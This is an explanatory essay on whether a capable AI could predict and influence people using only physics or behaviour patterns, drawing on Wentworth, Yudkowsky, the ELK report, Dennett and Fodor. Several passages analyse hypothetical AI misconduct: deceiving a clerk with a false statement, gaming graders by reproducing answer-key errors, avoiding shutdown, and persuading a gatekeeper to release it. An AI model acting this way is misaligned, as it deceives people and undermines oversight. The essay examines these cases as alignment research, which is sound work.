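# Can a Highly Capable AI Predict and Influence People Without Human Categories?

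## What would it mean to predict people without human categories?

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do in terms of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers of mind have long argued about how it works and whether a mature science could replace it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the related question of whether a very capable system could predict and influence people if nothing in its calculations represented a belief, a promise or even a person. Such a system might simulate the matter people are made of or fit patterns in their behaviour.

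### One visit, three predictions

A clerk works in a small office behind a locked door. At ten o'clock a man outside presses the bell, and the clerk looks at the clock, gets up and lets him in. There are at least three ways to predict this a few seconds ahead.

Most people would use folk psychology. They would reason that the clerk has an appointment at ten, will believe the applicant has come when he hears the bell, wants to see him, and so will open the door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), such reasoning requires at least attributing attitudes (a belief, a desire), giving them contents (that the applicant is outside), and understanding how attitudes combine to produce an action. This method can predict a lot from very little data. In an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's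 *Jerry A. Fodor*, a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and invites him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor replies that he will be on the three o'clock flight, and days later the two men meet at an airport thousands of miles from New York. Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

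A behavioural model is fitted to what people do in which circumstances, with no built-in account of physics or of minds. Suppose the office keeps a log of every ring for five years that records the time, the weekday, the number of rings and whether the door opened, but not anyone's reasons. A statistical model fitted to that log might give a 97 per cent chance that the door will open within twenty seconds. Behaviourism, which dominated much of psychology until the 1960s, similarly tried to explain behaviour by law-like links between stimulus and response. A behavioural model need not follow behaviourism, because fitting may produce any internal structure that helps, possibly including something that functions as a belief.

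A physical model predicts people by computing how their material parts move, whether it describes those parts as cells, molecules or quantum fields. A molecular model starts from the positions and motions of the molecules in the man's finger, the bell, the air and the clerk's body, and repeatedly calculates where they will be an instant later. Over the course of the calculation, pressure waves reach an ear, charged particles cross the membranes of nerve cells, and muscle fibres shorten. After an enormous number of steps, the model predicts that the door's molecules have moved away from the frame's, without ever using the concept of someone opening a door.

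All three methods may give the same forecast, but they need different information to update it when circumstances change. Say a colleague texts the clerk at two minutes to ten that the caller is a salesman. The folk psychologist revises one belief attributed to the clerk and now expects the door to stay shut. The behavioural model needs records of earlier messages like this one, or of similar enough cases. The physical model has to include the light from the phone's screen and its effects in the clerk's brain, but it needs no rule about salesmen.

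Any of these predictors can also be used to influence people. A system only has to predict the results of several possible actions (ring once, ring twice, call out "delivery") and take the one predicted to give the preferred result.

### The basic terms

The three methods differ in their ontologies, the sets of things and properties that a mind or model uses to represent the world. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* lists several possible ontologies: atoms and the void, classical physics, quantum mechanics, or everyday objects such as tables and people. One agent can have more than one ontology, as humans do. The folk psychologist at the office door has an ontology of clerks, callers, appointments and beliefs, while the fitted model has one of rings, times and door openings.

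Human categories are the concepts people ordinarily use for people and their affairs, such as person, belief, consent and company. Humans also invented the concept "electron", but it is not a human category in this sense. People use these categories for more than prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that folk psychology underlies moral, legal, educational and clinical practice. For example, to decide whether someone consented, a court has to ask what that person understood and intended.

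A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers or computes but does not observe directly. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives several examples. People infer trees, rocks and cars from the light that reaches their eyes, and they infer another person's happiness from evidence such as a smile. The atoms in a tree are also latent, since even a perfect reasoner could not work out all their positions from a video. Folk psychology and the physical model therefore both have latent variables, such as the clerk's belief about the caller in folk psychology and the exact state of the clerk's brain in the physical model.

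A microstate is a complete description of a system at the finest level the model uses. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the example of a box full of balls that bounce without losing energy. If the model tracks individual balls, the microstate gives the exact position and velocity of every one. A short summary gives only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, and a vast number of microstates fit it. "The clerk is at her desk" is the same kind of summary, because it leaves the position of nearly every molecule unspecified.

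The embedding of a concept is the rule for which states of a model count as the concept being present. (Machine-learning engineers also use "embedding" differently, for the list of numbers that represents a word in a network.) Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a forest simulated molecule by molecule. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but someone who wanted to count them would still need a rule for which clumps of molecules are trees. It is easy to write a rule for the office door, which is open when the molecules of the slab are more than a few centimetres from the frame. A rule for "the clerk believes that the applicant has come" would be far harder to write, because different brains, and one brain on different days, can hold that belief in different physical arrangements. Fodor held that the events psychology groups together look "wildly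 disjunctive" when described in physical terms, as a long list of alternative arrangements. But an embedding can also be short. Wentworth points out that in some neural networks the rule for "tree" is just the activity of a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few.

### Four claims about one system

People who ask whether an AI "has" human categories may have any of four claims in mind:

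1. **Containing.** The categories are somewhere in the system's model, so that a suitable rule would find them.
2. **Using.** The system's reasoning runs through them, so that a change to the category inside the system would change what it predicts or does.
3. **Reporting.** The system can answer questions that people put in those categories.
4. **Having goals in them.** What the system pursues is defined by those categories.

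The molecular simulation of the clerk contains her belief, and anyone who has the rule can find it there, but the program doesn't use it to compute the forces between molecules. Wentworth makes this distinction by imagining an AI that models the whole world in quantum fields. The example is in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, his essay on where he and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky differ.

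Trained neural networks show the same gap on a small scale. Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the network's internal activity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but when the researchers replaced the activity there with activity from another run, the model's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, replacing the activity changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. For *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a language model's final layer, using cases where the model had answered wrongly. In one test the probe recovered the right answer 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

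A more direct test is to change the features a probe relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activity into separate features and altered them in groups. Altering the features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while altering a smaller set changed both. This evidence doesn't settle whether a given network uses human categories, but it does mean that finding one inside the network doesn't settle the question either.

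A system can also use human categories without being able to report in them. In 2018 Uber was testing a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path partly from a typical goal for that class. The software generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. The car's driving depended on this very simple folk psychology, with one or two goals for each kind of road user. The human operator had no way to check how the software had classified an object. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and let her tag unusual events. Investigators learned about the classifications from recorded data.

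An AI can also report in human categories without using them to predict. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, describes a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The part of the AI that makes predictions might store only what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. A person thinks of the diamond's location in coarser terms, such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. An added component can translate between the two. It searches the points one by one for the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers that point, and gives that option as the answer.

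Christiano and his colleagues call a component of this kind a direct translator, because it takes its answer from what the AI's model represents. They contrast it with a human simulator, which predicts what a person who watched the video would believe. If a thief has tampered with the camera so that it still shows the stolen diamond, the direct translator's answer will be that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's that it is safe. Both answers use human categories, while the predictor underneath may represent only points in space.

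In the same vault example, a system might report in human categories while its goal is defined by something else. The part of the AI that chooses actions searches for those whose predicted video would get a high rating from human judges. If the designers add a direct translator and change nothing else, anyone who asks will learn that a plan loses the diamond, but the search will still rank that plan highly if the video looks good. To give the system a goal about the diamond itself, the designers would have to define the goal by something in its model that corresponds to the diamond. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes the same point with a machine whose goal is the number of paperclips in the world, and whose model of the world therefore has to include paperclips.

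### Why the difference matters

People give instructions in human categories, and a system acts on its own version of those instructions. When the two ontologies differ, someone or something has to supply a translation, which restates a concept, instruction or goal from one ontology in the terms of another. A translation can work well in the situations its makers had in mind and fail in others.

Uber's car failed in this way one night in March 2018, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at a place with no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her as a vehicle, then kept switching her class between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. With each change it dropped its record of where she had been, so it treated her as stationary or, a moment later, as moving along the next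 lane. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the software never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The car's category was narrower than the ordinary word "pedestrian", which covers anyone on foot. The software also held back emergency braking for a full second, and the operator was looking down until about a second before the crash.

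People had chosen that narrow category and could read it in the records, but a system whose ontology came entirely from training might have categories that nobody chose. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a commenter imagines telling such a system to improve a company in a way that the people giving the order would accept after long deliberation, and expects a satisfying result. Wentworth replies that in unfamiliar situations, the system's notion of what the company is and what counts as their accepting something might be very different from theirs.

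How far apart the two versions are likely to be depends partly on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, many different minds converge on much the same high-level concepts as they learn to predict the world. If so, a capable AI will tend to form concepts close to human ones, and translations can be short. Otherwise, translations may be very long or impossible.

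## How could an agent that models only physics deal with people?

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (10 June 2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis probably holds. He believed Yudkowsky rejected it, and gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right. Replying to the essay, the researcher Ozzie Gooen could not see how ontology could be the problem. He argued that an AI that talks with people and reasons about them must understand human concepts, or it would not understand the human world at all. Wentworth answered by describing an AI that deals with people very well without ever using their concepts.

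### The agent and its speaker

Wentworth's imaginary AI models the whole world as quantum fields, which physicists use to describe particles and the forces between them. Its model contains people, as the molecular simulation of the clerk did, but the AI calculates only with fields. Wentworth wanted to show how a system could be highly capable, and interact with people, without using the human ontology. He didn't expect a real AI to work this way.

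Gooen accepted that such an AI might run on quantum simulations almost all the time, but thought it would have to change its method to hold a conversation. Physics graduates can answer a school mechanics question without considering relativity or quantum effects, and Gooen expected the AI to switch to human concepts just as easily when a person asked it something. Wentworth replied that the AI wouldn't need to switch, because it could simulate what happens after each sound its loudspeaker might make, and then make the sound that leads to the outcome it wants.

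As a formula, the rule is:

a* = arg max over a in A of Σₓ P(x) · R(F(x, a))

A is the set of sounds the speaker can make, and x is a possible microstate of the world at this moment. The AI can't observe every particle, so it gives each microstate a probability, P(x). F(x, a) is the microstate that the simulation reaches a fixed time later if the speaker makes sound a, and R gives that final microstate a score. For each sound, the AI adds up the scores weighted by their probabilities. The sound with the highest total is a*. (Quantum mechanics predicts probabilities rather than single results, so a full version would average over those as well.)

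Nothing in the formula has to mention a person. A sound is a pattern of voltages in the speaker's coil, F follows from the laws of physics, and R might depend only on where a slab of wood ends up. "Open up, it's the manager" is one voltage pattern among a vast number, and the AI will choose it if the slab moves in more of the simulated futures. It doesn't have to know that the pattern is a sentence, let alone that the sentence is false. (Getting R to stand for something people care about is a separate and harder problem.)

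Another commenter in the thread points out that people already treat simple machines this way. Someone who wants a warmer room turns up the thermostat. They don't need to decide whether the thermostat "wants" its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, because all three descriptions fit how it normally works. The commenter thinks a superintelligent AI would deal with people as people deal with thermostats.

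Wentworth extended the argument to exams, where doing without the meanings of words seems hardest. Exam coaches often advise candidates to guess which answer the graders will mark as correct, rather than take the question literally. An AI could take that advice to its limit by treating the grader as a physical system and working out which pen marks would cause the grader to tick the answer. If a machine does the grading, the AI could simulate the person who wrote the answer key. If the key contained an error, the AI would reproduce it and get the mark, while a candidate who reasoned correctly about the subject would lose it.

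Yudkowsky had made a related point in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that people who rate an AI's answers make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will also predict those errors. But he assumed that this predictor would contain a psychological concept, whereas Wentworth's AI would predict the same errors from the physics of the rater's brain.

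### Why nothing would push it towards human categories

Gooen then asked whether an agent that could easily run a quantum simulation to answer a test could really fail to find a way to understand human ontologies. Wentworth replied, "Could it? Maybe. But why would it?" He argued that any objective, whether the AI's own goal or one its developers train it on, comes down to some physical outcome or signal. If the developers reward the AI each time a person presses a "good answer" button, for example, the quantum simulator will predict button presses better than any theory of what people find helpful, so neither the training nor the AI's own planning gives it a reason to adopt the theory.

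This argument assumes unlimited computing power. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth explained that a low-level physical model can do without abstractions only because it constantly passes around massive amounts of information. He didn't expect real systems to have anywhere near that capacity soon. A system with less capacity gains a lot from summaries such as "tree" or "human", which keep the information relevant to distant things and drop the rest. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He hadn't abandoned this outlook in 2024, when he told Gooen that he was playing devil's advocate and that his median view did not disagree with Gooen's.

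One commenter thought that the training data would also push an AI towards human categories. A model that learns from large amounts of English has to turn whatever it represents into English words, so training strongly favours translating well. The commenter also expected a preference for simple explanations to favour an ontology like an English speaker's. But another commenter observed that this kind of training penalises a model only when its next word fails to match the text, regardless of how the model found that word. A field simulator that could read the words off a simulated author would do equally well.

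### A clerk with nine cells

We can follow every step in a toy version of the office door. Suppose the clerk's brain has nine cells, each on or off, which gives 2⁹ = 512 microstates. She opens the door when at least five cells are on. An AI with a speaker outside the door can stay silent, play a short tone that switches on cells 1 to 3, or play a long tone that switches on cells 1 to 5. Neither tone affects the other cells. The AI prefers an open door above all, and if several choices would open it, the AI picks the quietest.

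The AI could use a lookup table with one line for every combination of microstate and sound. The table has 512 × 3 = 1,536 lines, each ending in "open" or "shut". The AI finds the three lines for the clerk's current microstate and picks the quietest sound that gives "open". The table's predictions are perfect, but it doesn't explain why they are right.

A step-by-step simulation replaces the table with a short procedure. It copies the state of the nine cells, switches on the ones that the tone affects, counts how many are on, and opens the simulated door if the count is five or more. If cells 2, 6 and 8 are on and the AI stays silent, the count is three and the door stays shut. The short tone switches on cells 1 and 3, which brings the count to five, and the door opens. The AI therefore plays the short tone.

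A folk psychologist would say that the clerk opens the door when she believes the caller is the manager. A model built on that idea needs only one bit, which is 1 if she believes it and 0 if she doesn't. The embedding of the belief is the rule "at least five cells on". As long as nobody plays a tone, this single bit predicts the door as well as all nine cells do. The tones are harder to predict from it:

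| Sound | Microstates in which the door opens, out of all 512 | Out of the 256 in which she does not yet believe |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 256 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Short tone | 456 (89%) | 200 (78%) |
| Long tone | 512 (100%) | 256 (100%) |

If the AI knows only that the clerk doesn't believe the caller is the manager, it has to play the long tone every time or accept that the short one will fail in 22 per cent of cases. The simulation can distinguish the cases where the short tone works from those where it fails. A finer everyday description would not fully do this. Suppose she is "nearly convinced" when four cells are on. If they are cells 1 to 4, the short tone changes nothing and the door stays shut. If they are cells 4 to 7, the short tone brings the count to seven and the door opens. The short tone works whenever at least two of cells 4 to 9 are on, and there is no ordinary word for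 that property.

However, when the toy simulation compares the count with five, it still computes exactly what the folk psychologist calls believing that the caller is the manager, though nothing in the program labels it as a belief. The simulation uses this belief, in the sense that its prediction would change if an engineer reversed the result of the comparison. The lookup table contains the belief without using it, because anyone could work it out from the 512 lines for silence, but the AI doesn't consult those lines to predict what a tone will do.

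Wentworth's quantum-field AI is harder to classify. No line of its program compares anything with five, but a correct prediction about the door depends on simulating whatever physical process in the clerk's brain makes the clerk stand up. Wentworth wrote that the AI doesn't run any of its reasoning through the human ontology. That is true of its equations and its search over sounds, but less clearly true of the simulated clerk, whose brain goes through the same states as the real clerk's.

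### How alien could an AI's categories be?

Yudkowsky doesn't rely on quantum fields when he argues, in item 33 of MIRI's list, that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He writes that nobody knows what it is thinking, both because its matrices of numbers are opaque and because their contents are very likely so alien that they would not translate well into human thought even if people could read them. He offers no evidence for this in item 33, but he gives something like a reason in item 32. Words are only a trace of human thinking, he argues, so a system that learns to imitate the words doesn't copy the thinking underneath.

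Yudkowsky took a more graded view in a comment the day after Wentworth's essay appeared. He expected an AI's ontology to match the human one noticeably for concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected a poorer match for concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the poorest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since how easy a proof is depends on who is reading it. An AI that has nothing like effort may have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He added that "easy to understand" might still be general enough to have some counterpart in an AI.

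The nine-cell clerk shows how such a category could arise. To choose a sound, the AI only has to know whether the door will open anyway (256 microstates), needs the short tone (200) or needs the long one (56). "Will open anyway" coincides with the clerk's belief. The line between the 200 and the 56 depends on which tones the speaker can play, not on anything the clerk would recognise about herself, and an AI with different tones would draw it elsewhere.

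People disagree about which concepts are reflective. One commenter in the thread lists "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another objects that after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that two people were never married while others say they were, depending on how much weight each gives to religious and civil law. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) heavily reflective.

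About a year and a half later, Wentworth replied that he had come to doubt that corrigibility is reflective, and he agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do. But he argued that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any system that predicts humans, because it describes the thing being predicted. This distinction matters for categories such as belief and consent. People often understand one another by asking what they would think in the other person's place, and an AI built very differently might not be able to do that. It could still learn what people believe and agree to by studying them as a species, much as a person might study intelligent extraterrestrials.

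Yudkowsky's two statements are hard to reconcile, since a mind with recognisable thoughts about electrons is not alien on a staggering scale. A commenter who compared them couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind, and noted that he was "not particularly happy" with the 2022 list. Another, who used to work at MIRI, remembered him as fairly optimistic about matching ontologies, because a concept such as the carbon atoms in a diamond stays stable. A third thought the MIRI view mainly concerns the rest of an AI's mind, such as its planning and motivation, which could be alien even if its model of the world were familiar.

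Christiano and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an AI's ontology might fail to match a person's:

- **Lower-level.** The AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void, while people think of solid bodies, fluids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand". The three researchers find this a useful picture but don't think it very likely. If it did happen, they expect that the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out.
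- **Higher-level.** The AI makes long-term predictions from an alien sociology, with principles about how ideas spread that never refer to what any individual prefers or believes. It could still derive predictions about individuals from those principles, including what they will say. The danger is that anyone who trains it to answer questions may get a human simulator instead of a direct translator.
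- **Messy.** The AI's categories are neither higher nor lower than human ones, and a person might not recognise them as abstractions at all. This is by far the researchers' greatest worry.

They illustrate the messy kind with large language models. In 2021 researchers could recognise some of the structures inside these models but not many others. Christiano and his colleagues thought the rest might mostly be familiar concepts that nobody had found yet. They also thought some of the models' computation might be alien, with no short explanation, and that the models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

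Wentworth's AI is an extreme case of the lower-level kind. It shows that an AI could in principle be highly capable without using human categories, but it is a poor guide to what real systems will be like. People know roughly how fields relate to a clerk, since she is made of them, but with a messy ontology they might not know what kind of relation to look for.

### Could such a system read a book or manipulate anyone?

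One commenter under Wentworth's essay argued that an AI with a completely alien ontology would be much less dangerous than it sounds. It could not learn about electrons from physics books, because it would not understand the text or even the equations. It would have to redo the science itself, and experiments take time however fast a computer runs. It also couldn't manipulate people effectively or recognise them as a threat, so it might be decades or centuries before it could stop them from unplugging it. If it did understand some human concepts, it could probably come to understand human science and human values too. The commenter did not think that understanding those values would make the AI share them.

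Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, gives a longer version of the argument about books. He argues that to keep designing more intelligent successors without human help, an AI would need much of what people know about physics and manufacturing, which they have recorded mainly in words, diagrams and tools. Suppose it has all the equations of physics, many of which include the speed of light. To use them, it has to know what light is. People could show it the sun, lightning and fire, but it would still have to generalise from these examples, identify the instruments that produce and detect light, and distinguish a textbook's use of the word from a poet's.

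Jilk concludes that to use what humans have already learned, an AI would need something functionally similar to the human ability to link words with rich, overlapping bodies of experience, so that each can call up the other. Without it, the AI would have to rediscover a substantial fraction of human knowledge. He doesn't claim that this ability is necessary for understanding the world and acting in it.

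This argument doesn't apply to Wentworth's quantum-field AI, because by assumption it already has the laws of physics and a good estimate of the state of the world. It can treat a textbook as a pattern of ink, simulate an engineer reading it, and compute what she will build. It doesn't need the concept of a threat either. If someone shuts it down in a simulated future and that outcome scores badly, the AI will choose a different action.

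A commenter suggested that an AI with no notion of "easy to understand" might be bad at persuading a human gatekeeper to release it, because it might focus on arguments too complex for a person to follow. But a good enough simulation would show those arguments failing to persuade the gatekeeper, just as the toy simulation shows when the short tone will fail, and the AI would then try other sounds.

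The objection is stronger against a system that must first learn how the world works. Progress may be slow if it learns by experiment, as the commenter says. A system that learns from text will do better the more it understands what the writers meant by their words. Language models learned largely from text, and they can discuss human concepts such as consent as well as physical ones such as electrons.

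Even so, an AI can understand a set of concepts without using them to model the world. A commenter who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis gives the example of a four-year-old who thinks that the government does bad things because there are Evil people in it, and that replacing them with Good people would fix it. An adult can follow this reasoning and still ignore it when thinking about government. The commenter expects powerful AIs to treat adult human concepts the same way, because they will need a different set of concepts to predict the world much more accurately than people do.

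Such an AI could read human books and persuade human readers. But if it learned about people from their writing, it would probably have to use human categories to predict them, even if it used those categories for nothing else. An adult predicting what the child will say next likewise has to take the idea of Evil people into account, because the child's answer depends on it. Wentworth's AI avoids this only because it can compute the child's next words from the physics of the child's brain.

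## Does a predictor that uses only physics miss anything about people?

Decades before Wentworth described his quantum-field AI, philosophers were arguing about a similar predictor, an imagined race of Martians. The main parties to the debate agree that people are entirely physical, so a good enough physicist could in principle predict everything they do. They disagree about whether that physicist would still miss something.

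### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing consists of and what is acting on it, and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined doing it for the entire universe.

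Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and the predictor then has to go back to physics.

With the intentional stance, the predictor works out what a rational agent in the thing's position ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. For example, a man might believe something false because Jones told him, and because he knows that Jones is clever and did not mean to deceive him.

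Dennett thinks that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. This definition seems too broad. We could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so the intentional stance adds no predictive power. With people, the stance is often the only practical way to make predictions. But this appears to make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is.

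### The Martians on Wall Street

Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a story that illustrates this problem. Suppose Martians find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see only particles, not brokers, buildings or bids. They can predict days in advance the ink marks on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. If people count as believers only because observers like us need the intentional stance to predict them, then we are not believers from the Martians' point of view.

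Dennett answers that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success if they took it would be an objective fact about people, and the Martians would be missing that fact. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But those movements could have been different in countless ways, or a different person could have placed the order, without changing what the market did next. If the Martians don't see this, they have failed to see a real pattern. Likewise, Dennett argues, nobody understands an engine without realising that various devices could screw into the spark plug's socket and work equally well.

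His next example is a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. The Earthling can tell from her replies that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and hears her ask for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate far more, including how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian, who couldn't see how anyone would know, without the calculations, that the person who got out of the car at the shop would get back in.

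Dennett then points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats that Earthling as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He could patch the story by having the Earthling learn the Martians' language, which they transmit by X-rays, and pass as one of them. But he argues more broadly that, although the Martians might fail to recognise people as believers, they must have the concept of a believer, because anyone who observes, theorises, predicts and communicates must see themselves as one. In a note he allows that there might be marvellous, invulnerable entities that do none of these things, but he can't see why anyone would call them intelligent.

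Someone in Dennett's audience at Oxford objected that the Martian need not be surprised by the Earthling's success, because it could include the Earthling in its physics and predict the exact X-rays that the disguised Earthling would send. Dennett agreed, but replied that the Earthling's forecast would then appear in the Martian's results word by word, as if on a Ouija board. The Martian would still be baffled that machinery so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them.

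On this answer, the Martian can now predict the car, the Earthling and the Earthling's forecast, and lacks only an explanation of why the forecast comes true. It can partly explain even that, because it can trace both the sounds on the telephone and the later drive home to processes in the caller's brain. It also can't be baffled by a true sentence unless it already reads the X-rays as a sentence. A machine that ran the same calculations without reading anything as a sentence would make the same predictions and never be puzzled.

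Dennett also offers little argument for his claim that every intelligent predictor must see itself as a believer. The claim is plausible for Martians who make bets with one another. But a program that forecasts the weather doesn't represent itself as forecasting, and it isn't obvious that a far more capable program would have to.

Later critics have objected that the Martian's surprise has little to do with minds. Suppose a rock is about to roll down a rugged slope with a line painted across it half-way down. The Earthling sees nothing that could stop the rock and predicts that it will cross the line. A Martian who can only compute the rock's path bounce by bounce will find this as surprising as the prediction about the car. If the Martian can also reason that anything travelling from the top to the bottom must pass the middle, the surprise disappears, and the Martian hasn't needed any concept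 of belief. So the contest may only show that a step-by-step simulation gives a poor understanding of its subject, whether that is a person or a rock.

### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's reply depends on there being a real pattern for the Martians to miss. Ten years later, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposed a test for one. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if it is sent dot by dot. The picture contains a real pattern if a shorter description of it exists, whether or not anyone can find that description.

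His example is a set of pictures that each show five black bars, spoiled to different degrees by random errors. The sender can describe the bars briefly and then list the dots that are wrong. It takes ten bits to pick out one dot from 900, so the list is short if only nine dots are wrong, but it soon grows longer than the picture itself. A more efficient code needs about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where p is the share of wrong dots and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Leaving aside the short description of the bars, the two methods compare as follows:

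| Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with an efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

At 25 per cent noise, the level in two of Dennett's pictures, the bars are still a real pattern, but describing them saves less than a fifth of the bits. At 50 per cent, it saves none.

Folk psychology is sometimes wrong too, but Dennett thinks it saves an enormous amount of work. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, though nobody could do it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the chemical signals from nerve to nerve.

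He uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented, to show how such patterns can arise from simple physics. The game has a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, each cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on, and otherwise it will be off. A horizontal row of three cells that are on therefore becomes a vertical one. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come on.

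That rule is the entire physics of this world, and anyone who applies it can predict every later state without error. People who watch the grid soon start to talk about larger things, such as gliders and eaters. A glider is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell ever moves. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks. Predictions about gliders and eaters are quick but slightly risky, since stray debris can break either pattern.

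Such parts could in principle make up a computer that runs any program, including one that plays chess. It would need about ten trillion cells and a screen some three kilometres across. Someone who realised it was playing chess could predict what it would do by working out White's best move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. A Martian who never noticed the chess would still be right about every cell, but would lack this short description of what the computer was doing.

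The test doesn't always pick out one correct description. In another of Dennett's examples, two people bet on what a woman named Ella will do, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. Each account might be reliable over the long run, even though they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. If she does, the loser can attribute the error to noise, just as the winner did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks both patterns could be real, with no deeper fact that settles which one gives her true beliefs. He adds that creatures with different senses or interests might easily see patterns that people can't.

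Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, doubts that Dennett has even described the pattern people use. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and people don't. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as circumstances require, but in *True Believers* he sets aside the hard question of how to do that. If Stich is right, the Martians would have to learn the particular ways in which people reason badly to have the whole of folk psychology.

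### Laws that physics does not state

Fodor's defence of higher-level sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974) would apply even if physics were easy to calculate. He supposes that Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good, is true. Every payment is a physical event, so physics applies to each one. But people pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques, and what these payments have in common physically doesn't matter to the law. An "immortal econophysicist" who waited until the end of history might find a physical description that fitted every payment ever made. Fodor thinks it would still not be a law, because it would not cover the forms of money that people could have used but never did.

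Fodor accepts that every event in economics or psychology is a physical event, but he denies that every *kind* of event in those sciences must match a kind in physics. A description can be true of many things without picking out a kind. Many things have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, for example, but no science has laws about them as a group. Joining descriptions with "or" doesn't create a kind either. Sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and friction causes heat, but Fodor doubts there is a law that sunlight or friction causes carbohydrates or heat. For the same reason, a long list of the physical forms of payment doesn't pick out a kind in physics.

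His account also explains why the laws of psychology can have exceptions even if those of physics have none. Suppose many different brain states count as wanting a drink, and nearly all of them lead to movements that count as reaching for one. A few may not, and physics or biology will explain why.

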